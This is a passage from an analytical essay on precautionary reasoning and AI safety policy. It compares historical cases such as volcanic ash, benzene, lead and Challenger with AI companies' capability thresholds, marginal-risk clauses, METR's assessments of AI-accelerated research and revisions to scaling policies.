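3. By the time anyone has proof, the harm may already have happened.
4. Restricting the activity by mistake would do less damage than allowing it by mistake.
5. The activity should therefore stay restricted until the people who want it show that it is safe enough.

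The first three premises are fairly easy to accept for both volcanic ash and advanced AI, although the second needs a standard for "credible", since otherwise any imaginable disaster would qualify. The principle depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a claim about the relative size of two costs. Applying the principle therefore requires the same comparison as the simple rule.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that every choice carries risk, including the choice to restrict, so a principle that forbids risky actions also forbids restriction. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market until it is proven safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, often the new or vivid ones, and overlook the rest. An AI model that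 helps criminals find flaws in software can also help others find and repair them, so withholding the model also harms people whose software would have been repaired.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies by limiting when the principle applies. Gardiner borrows from John Rawls three conditions under which it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad: decision makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the risky option's worst outcome is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

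This answers much of the objection, because most drugs and most software don't meet all the conditions. Sunstein also accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The conditions held reasonably well for ash on 15 April 2010, but less well a few days later, because the gains from flying again had become large and measurements were reducing the uncertainty.

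For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He points to AI's benefits in medicine and science, and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If the danger of their doing so is realistic, halting and continuing both have an unacceptable worst outcome, and Gardiner's principle no longer favours either. The principle is easier to apply to a smaller choice, such as whether to release one model before its safeguards against biological weapons are ready, because a company that waits usually loses at most some months of sales and use.

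### What a delay can buy

A delay is worth more if someone uses it to learn something. In the earlier example, suppose the probability of disaster is either one in 100 or one in 10,000, and analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that it is one in 100. Releasing the model now has an expected cost of $307 million. Holding it for a year costs $200 million.

A third option is to wait three months, at a cost of $50 million, while researchers find out which probability is right. If it is the higher one, the company waits another nine months and loses a further $150 million. If it is the lower one, the company releases the model and accepts $10 million of expected harm. The expected total is

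50 + 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 10 = $102 million

or about half the cost of the full delay. But if there were only a 2 percent chance of the higher probability, immediate release would cost about $30 million in expectation, and even the short delay would not be worth its price.

The calculation assumes that the study gives a clear answer. If researchers can't recruit enough people to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, the company may wait three months and still not know which it has. The case for waiting also depends on whether the company can reverse its decision. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so it can learn something after release. Once it has published the weights, it can't get them back, so the case for learning first is much stronger.

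The six days of closed airspace in 2010 were expensive, but they led to measurements of the ash and an agreement among engine makers, whereas two decades of zero tolerance had produced almost no knowledge.

### Benzene and the burden of proof

Someone has to choose a default for the period when the evidence is incomplete. A US dispute over benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, showed how much can depend on that choice.

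From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million, averaged over a working day. In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 part per million. Its evidence came mainly from workers who had breathed much higher concentrations. OSHA reasoned that nobody had shown any dose of a carcinogen to be safe, so the limit should be the lowest that industry could feasibly meet. It did not estimate how many deaths the change would prevent, but it put the cost at $266 million for equipment, about $200 million in other first-year expenses and $34 million in each later year.

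Industry groups sued, and an appeals court blocked the new limit. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld that ruling by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA first had to show that exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk of harm. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, he wrote, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could use cautious assumptions. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

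OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with a risk estimate. It calculated that 45 years of work at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million. The old limit of 10 parts per million had therefore allowed a risk almost 100 times as high as Stevens's example of a risk that might be significant.

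William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan (1989) estimated that exposures above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths. OSHA also contributed to that delay, along with the Court, because it did not propose a replacement until December 1985.

Even on these figures, the 1978 limit doesn't clearly pass the simple rule. OSHA's estimated costs total about $770 million over ten years, or between $1.6 million and $26 million for each leukaemia death prevented. Prices are now about five times as high, so that is roughly $8 million to $130 million in today's money. American nuclear regulators' figure for radiation works out at about $10 million, so the benzene rule passes that test only if the number of deaths prevented is near the top of the estimated range. The comparison leaves out other diseases that benzene causes and equipment that would have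 lasted beyond 1987, so it probably understates the benefit.

The Court was right that OSHA should try to estimate the risk, and OSHA's later success suggests the demand was reasonable. The damage came from leaving the old limit in force until the estimate was ready. Nobody had shown that 10 parts per million was safe either, but nobody had to defend that limit because it already existed. An interim limit between the two figures would have shared the burden of uncertainty between employers and workers.

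### When a rival doesn't wait

The simple rule assumes that restricting an activity prevents the harm. An AI company that holds back a model can't be sure of this, because a rival may release a similar one. Several companies have therefore made their safeguards depend partly on what other developers do.

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the clause may be changed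 or removed.

Companies have a financial reason to want such a clause. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skips similar monitoring can use that computing power to train models or serve customers.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace the history of Anthropic's exception, which was very narrow at first. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, from 2024, extended the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In February 2026 the third version dropped the company's implied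 promise to pause whenever it couldn't keep risk acceptable.

Anthropic now describes safety as a "collective action problem", meaning that each company's best choice depends on what the others do, and all can end up worse off if they act separately. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*, in a remark quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

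Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can already make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

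OpenAI and Anthropic thus put the burden of proof on opposite sides. If OpenAI doesn't know how well a rival protects its model, OpenAI has to keep its own safeguards. Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply without that knowledge, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Developers keep much about their security secret, so their rivals will often not know, and the default may matter more than the conditions. A default also kept the benzene limit at 10 parts per million.

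### Marginal risk

These clauses are based on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. Some companies include it in the threshold itself. Jackson and colleagues quote Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks, which counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". OpenAI applies it later. Its threshold for biological weapons uses a fixed baseline, but its safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether the safeguards are good enough.

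The main criticism is that comparing each model with the last makes rising danger look normal. Suppose companies accept any model that raises the existing risk by less than 30 percent, and each new model raises it by 25 percent. Every release passes, but after ten releases the risk is more than nine times its starting level.

Judging models by marginal risk can also leave no company responsible for most of the harm. Suppose two companies have similar models. Either model alone would add $10 billion a year in cybercrime, but both together would add $11 billion, because most criminals need only one. Once the first company has released its model, the second adds only $1 billion. The first company can then say that keeping its own model on the market also adds only $1 billion. Both claims are true, but together they account for only $2 billion of the $11 billion in harm.

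Developers reply that one firm's restraint may do little for the public. In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, the high estimate of one in 100 gives an expected harm of $1 billion, spread evenly over the year. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model in three months, holding back for a year prevents only about a quarter of that harm, a benefit of $250 million, which is barely more than the $200 million cost. If the rival's model is already available and holding back prevents 5 percent of the harm, the benefit is $50 million, which is less than the cost, so the company should release.

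The arithmetic is sound if the rival's behaviour is fixed, but Amodei gives evidence that it isn't. When new recruits told other companies that they had chosen Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". If safer behaviour spreads in this way, one firm's restraint prevents more than its own share of the harm, and weakening its safeguards must likewise add more than that share. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, others face pressure to match it. Williams and Freund similarly worry that other developers will use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

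They still prefer the new policy to retaining a promise to pause with an exception for competitors, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic must say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look limited. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must also publish a comparison with competitors and explain what it has done to seek regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, must approve the decision.

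These duties are an improvement because they make the argument visible, but publicly admitting that a risk is high doesn't reduce it. Williams and Freund doubt that such an admission would provoke the same public reaction as a pause.

Marginal risk is a reasonable way to decide whether a single release will make things worse this month, but a poor way to decide how much danger the public should accept, because that depends on all the models together. Common rules would let companies hold back without falling behind one another. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. A single company can evidently hold back on its own too, since *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the same day that Anthropic had just paused the general release of new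 advanced models.

### Who pays for a mistake

The simple rule adds up costs without asking who bears them, and the answer differs between aviation, the workplace and AI.

| | Who pays if the limit is too strict | Who pays if it is too lax | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic ash | Airlines and travellers | Passengers and crew, but also the airline and the engine maker | The airline, in a safety case that a regulator can refuse |
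| Benzene at work | Employers and their customers | Workers, often decades later | The regulator, since 1980 |
| Advanced AI | Developers, and people who would have benefited from the model | Anyone, including people who never used it | The developer, mostly to its own executives |

An airline that flies through too much ash may lose an aircraft worth many millions, along with its reputation, so it has strong reasons to be careful even without a regulator. An employer who exposed workers to benzene in 1978 faced much weaker pressure, because leukaemia can take years to appear and doctors can rarely trace a case to a particular factory.

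AI developers are probably closer to the employer. A disaster traced to a particular model could ruin its developer, but investigators may be unable to tell which of several models a criminal used. Even a ruined company could pay for only a small part of a catastrophe. A developer weighing its own gains and losses will therefore tend to accept more risk than the public would.

This is a good reason to make developers prove their case to someone outside the company. They are also better placed to gather evidence than OSHA was, because they own the model, run the tests and can see how customers use it, whereas OSHA had to collect evidence about other people's factories.

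## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier model of its own, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In one of the company's trials, participants who planned how to acquire such a weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it turned on classifiers to block dangerous exchanges about weapons and added more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

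Two months later OpenAI gave its first "High" rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm, and described the rating as a precaution. Executives made the decision at both companies. Both companies had expected to reach the threshold and had safeguards ready by the day of release, so acting on weak evidence didn't stop either from selling its product.

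Keeping the safeguards running proved harder. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months in its contractors' conversations with its models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic retroactively raised its February estimate of the risk, though only to "low". Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added danger was probably modest. Still, the company had complied on paper while part of the promised response was missing, and nobody noticed for months.

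### OpenAI's first "Critical" models

Unlike the precautionary ratings of 2025, OpenAI's next major rating was based on a confirmed capability. The company had warned in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, and in September 2026 it confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. The AI Security Institute's tests in December support OpenAI's judgement.

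The Critical rule halts development only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. In September, when it announced the rating, the company was still working out how to write its safeguards for training into the framework, although it was already using some. OpenAI's own leaders had the authority to decide whether these counted as "specified". An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company had satisfied the rule or had continued development while it finished writing the rule.

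### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research took much longer to settle, and the process is better documented publicly. The open question was whether AI had helped to double the pace of progress.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May. It agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers. METR recommended reporting measurements that would reveal such a speedup earlier.

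Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. By then the company had two unreleased models more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its best public model. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), staff were heavily using the stronger one, Model 2, to write software and automate engineering. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems.

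Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, notes that the company was less confident in this view than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

The confidential version gave a less reassuring central estimate of just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the confidential figures that one early indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but a reader could just as well have imagined 1.3. METR was right to suggest that "roughly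 two" would have been more informative, because a public report on a threshold ought to make clear how close the company is to it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the "early warning threshold" by then. Both can be true because a warning level is supposed to lie well below the level where harm begins. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

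### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR also published a broader assessment the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

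Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's progress was fairly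 slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. That explanation is much harder to defend when the newer, unreleased models are included. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in one model's documentation about six weeks earlier to about 1.7 in another's.

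METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff had no consensus.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. The company told METR it made them to avoid helping other developers accelerate. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could spread the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which purpose each one serves. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz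 wants Congress to demand the full report, which would let someone outside the company check it without giving it to competitors.

### Had Anthropic already crossed the line?

Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic had met its own definition of the threshold. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares METR's estimate of the pace of progress with the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained before AI was contributing much. She concludes that progress was now about twice as fast and that AI was plausibly responsible.

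That comparison is only half of the test, because progress must also be twice as fast as it would be *without* AI. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the change. If the causes multiply, AI's contribution is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

and the other causes contribute a factor of about 1.15. Without AI, then, progress would already be 15 percent faster than it used to be, and AI makes it 1.74 times as fast as that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrive at 1.7 from METR's figures. On this comparison Anthropic would still be slightly short of its threshold. It would reach it if overall progress were about 2.4 times as fast as before, which is well within METR's range.

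So Cotra may be right, but METR's public figures can't establish it. The dispute also matters less than it might seem, because nobody has argued that it is safe for AI to speed up research 1.7 times but unsafe for it to do so twofold. Because the estimate is so uncertain, a company that wants an early warning should treat either figure as a reason to act.

Cotra's more important argument is that for overall progress to double, AI must help researchers fit three years of algorithmic discoveries into one. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times, which equals three years of tripling (3 × 3 × 3).

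Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Her range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because each discovery is harder to find than the last.

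Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra admits her figure could be far off, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But if she is even roughly right, a threshold based on the overall pace of progress gives a rather late warning, because AI would be doing the equivalent of most of the research work before the pace doubled.

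### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks. American law requires a company doing this to file a description of its business and risks. Anthropic revised its filing twice, and Zinner compared the versions.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's or METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two |
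| 26 October | Share-offering filing | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration in the past |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress is about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise |
| 9 November | Documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
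| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are a day apart and seem to conflict, but both can be true. The documentation covers only Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic judged did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The filing covers a trend across many models, including some Anthropic had not yet built, and under the policy an expected doubling is enough. For example, Anthropic could truthfully write both statements if progress had been 1.8 times as fast over the past year and it forecast 2.3 times for the next.

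Outsiders can hardly check this determination. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned from a document written for investors that the company had met one of its most important safety thresholds.

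A company normally has a reason to deny that it has crossed a threshold. A share offering changes the incentives, because investors can sue over a risk that the company left out, and some may see faster research as an advantage. This is a reason to be cautious about treating Anthropic's filing as an admission against its own interest. It doesn't mean that Anthropic exaggerated, since METR's estimate supports the same conclusion.

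If the models did cross the threshold by 15 July, Anthropic took 118 days to recognise it. At double the usual pace, nearly eight months of normal progress would happen in that time. Anthropic had its new safeguards running on the day it released Opus 4 in 2025, but an acceleration in research has no release date, and the evidence for it builds up gradually.

Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to pursue the security, logging, testing and reporting work in its policy, but not to stop training or withhold a model. Anthropic said in its filing that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its own research as AI does more of the work, and the logging addresses that danger. On 10 November the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more.

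### Critics and a pause

Some critics thought this response was far too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against dangerous AI development, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then builds the next generation. The institute accuses Anthropic of warning the public about this process while promoting it to investors. Its chair, Max Tegmark, wrote that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces". Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called on the company to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

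More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters the next day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco reported. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to strengthen security and improve the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no specific incident or concern prompted the decision.

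Nolan adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These moves may matter more than the six-week delay, because a delay improves safety only if people use the time for safety work.

Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary. The threshold probably helped create the pressure for a pause, along with METR's findings and the protests, but no rule required a pause. In April 2010, by contrast, regulators closed the airspace, so airlines had no choice about whether to fly there.

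Amodei answers the critics with the "Race to the Top", but he admits "a real tension" in it, because being ahead also accelerates the field. He wants the law to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and to stop companies from training or releasing models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The critics' charge of hypocrisy is partly fair. Anthropic's policy contains no such block, and the company kept using AI to speed up its research while it worked out whether it had crossed the threshold. But Aguirre's demand depends on laws that don't yet exist. If Anthropic stopped alone, a competitor with similar models could continue, and the public would probably lose the most detailed account any company has allowed of how fast AI research is accelerating.

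Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try this itself, but for only 14 days. METR's assessment took 78 days. An outside evaluator could complete a similar study within a 90-day wait, but in 14 days it could do little more than repeat tests it had already prepared.

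## When should a threshold be moved?

Anthropic last revised its threshold for automated AI research on 8 July 2026. METR thinks the company's models had plausibly crossed that threshold by 15 July. The dates don't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to stay below it, and a company that sets a limit before it knows the dangerous level has to be able to correct that limit. But outsiders need a way to tell whether a company changed a limit to correct it or to avoid crossing it. The histories of lead poisoning, genetic engineering and the space shuttle help, because in each case people kept changing a limit while they were still learning about the danger.

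### Lead in children's blood

Six times since 1970, American health authorities have lowered the blood-lead level that calls for action in a child. According to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services, the level was 60 micrograms per decilitre before 1970, then 40 in 1970, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. The national Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut it to 5 in 2012 and 3.5 in 2021.

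The early limits were meant to catch children with obvious lead poisoning. Researchers then looked for subtler damage. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared children with high and low levels of lead in their baby teeth. None had symptoms, but the high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies covering 1,333 children. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre went with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a rise from 10 to 20 with a further loss of 1.9. Each microgram therefore did the most damage below 10, the official "level of concern" at the time. Ruckart, Jones and colleagues state in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value* (2021) that no safe level exists.

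The 2012 change based on this evidence raised the number of children who needed follow-up from under 100,000 to 450,000, according to ISHN's *Lead gets a new label from CDC*.

Since there was no safe level to find, CDC also redefined the limit as the level that 97.5 percent of young children fall below. CDC's *Standard Surveillance Definitions and Classifications* calls for recalculating it every four years from the two latest national surveys. A limit defined this way falls whenever children's exposure falls, even if nobody has learned anything new about harm. CDC warns that a child below the limit is not necessarily free from harm.

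CDC published the rule but didn't follow it on time. The first update was due in 2016. *The CDC blood lead reference value for children* (2019) reports that a figure of 3.5, based on surveys from 2011 to 2014, was still under review in early 2019. CDC didn't adopt it until 2021. But because the rule was public, anyone could see that the agency was late.

A similar rule would be dangerous for AI. A limit based on the typical child becomes stricter as lead exposure falls, but a limit based on the typical AI model would become looser with every generation, because models are becoming more capable.

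### Recombinant DNA

In February 1975, 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They recommended matching the containment for each experiment to its "perceived hypothetical risk" (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The risk was hypothetical because nobody had seen an organism containing recombinant DNA cause harm.

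The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this advice into rules in June 1976. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the rules banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and set four levels of containment for the rest, from ordinary laboratory precautions to ultrasecure buildings. The director published his reasons on the same day (NIH, 1976).

Most of the work used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists agreed that adding foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH issued looser rules in December 1978. In experiments reported in 1979, researchers put the complete DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. NIH relaxed the rules further in the early 1980s.

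The evidence was incomplete because it mostly concerned one strain, and both researchers and the first biotechnology companies wanted looser rules. But the mouse experiment was a real test, because the researchers looked for the danger in conditions where they could have found it.

The lack of any clear process for revising the 1976 rules may have been a bigger problem than their strictness. Without such a process, a proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to break them. Even so, the rules probably delayed the field by no more than two or three years.

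### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. Gas had also damaged O-rings on earlier flights. The second O-ring in the joint had always held, so NASA waived its requirements for the seals and kept flying while engineers worked on the problem, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*.

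The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a rule, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers' fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan writes that analysis of the damage and later successful flights had convinced engineers that it was safe to fly. She does not think anyone was knowingly gambling. Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that so many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission that damaged O-rings did not stand out as a warning.

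At each review, NASA compared the latest damage with the damage it had accepted at the previous one, instead of with the original requirement. The standard could therefore become much weaker without anyone deciding to weaken it.

The successful flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, which is compatible with any disaster rate up to about 14 percent, or one flight in seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found a worse mistake. Gas had burned a third of the way to the depth at which the seal would fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. But the rings were not supposed to burn at all. The damage showed that engineers didn't understand the joint, so they couldn't use the depth of the burn to calculate a safety margin. Airlines made a milder version of NASA's argument in May 2010,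 when they cited thousands of flights without problems as a reason to relax the ash rules.

NASA had also stopped estimating the overall risk. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that managers stopped this during the Apollo programme because the predictions were appalling and they feared the public's reaction. The shuttle's designers then accepted a risk that was high and unknown.

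### A test for revisions

These cases suggest four conditions for an honest revision:

1. It rests on new evidence about harm. Cost can be a good reason to accept more risk, but then the company should admit that it is accepting more.
2. The reasons are public before the change takes effect, preferably with a rule for when to revise, like CDC's.
3. Someone who gains nothing from the change has approved it.
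4. Loosening the limit takes as much evidence as tightening it, and no more.

The last condition is the most debatable. A limit that is too loose may do irreversible harm, so perhaps loosening a limit should take stronger evidence than tightening it. But the safety margin already allows for that risk. If regulators also demand stronger evidence for loosening, a limit that began too strict may never be loosened.

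Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is worse. That is fair when outsiders can see the evidence, but when most of it is confidential, they have to rely more on who made the change and when, and some suspicion is reasonable.

### What the AI companies changed

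Anthropic publishes "redlines", copies of its policy with the changes marked. The table compares the wording before and after the main revisions at three companies.

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, persuasion (April 2025) | A tracked danger with its own risk levels | Not tracked |
| Anthropic, security (May 2025) | Need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider |
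| Google DeepMind, manipulation (September 2025) | No threshold | A threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks (February 2026) | Under investigation, with a decision on a threshold to follow | No entry |
| Anthropic, AI research (February 2026) | Two thresholds: automates an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerates progress | One threshold: fits two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
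| Anthropic, novel weapons (May 2026) | Significantly helps with a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Replaces scarce experts in making a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 |

Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks is the hardest to defend. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) named cyber operations as the one capability that might need stronger safeguards but had no clear threshold yet. The company promised to keep assessing the danger and hoped to publish an update about every six months. It also said the evidence might show that no threshold was needed, for instance if the same abilities helped defenders.

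Version 3.0 dropped the subject without giving a reason. Anthropic had never set a threshold for such attacks, so the change removed a public promise to work out whether it needed one. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided these attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. If so, it could have said that in one sentence. Two months after version 3.0, the company introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which later completed a 32-step simulated attack.

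### Rewriting the research and weapons thresholds

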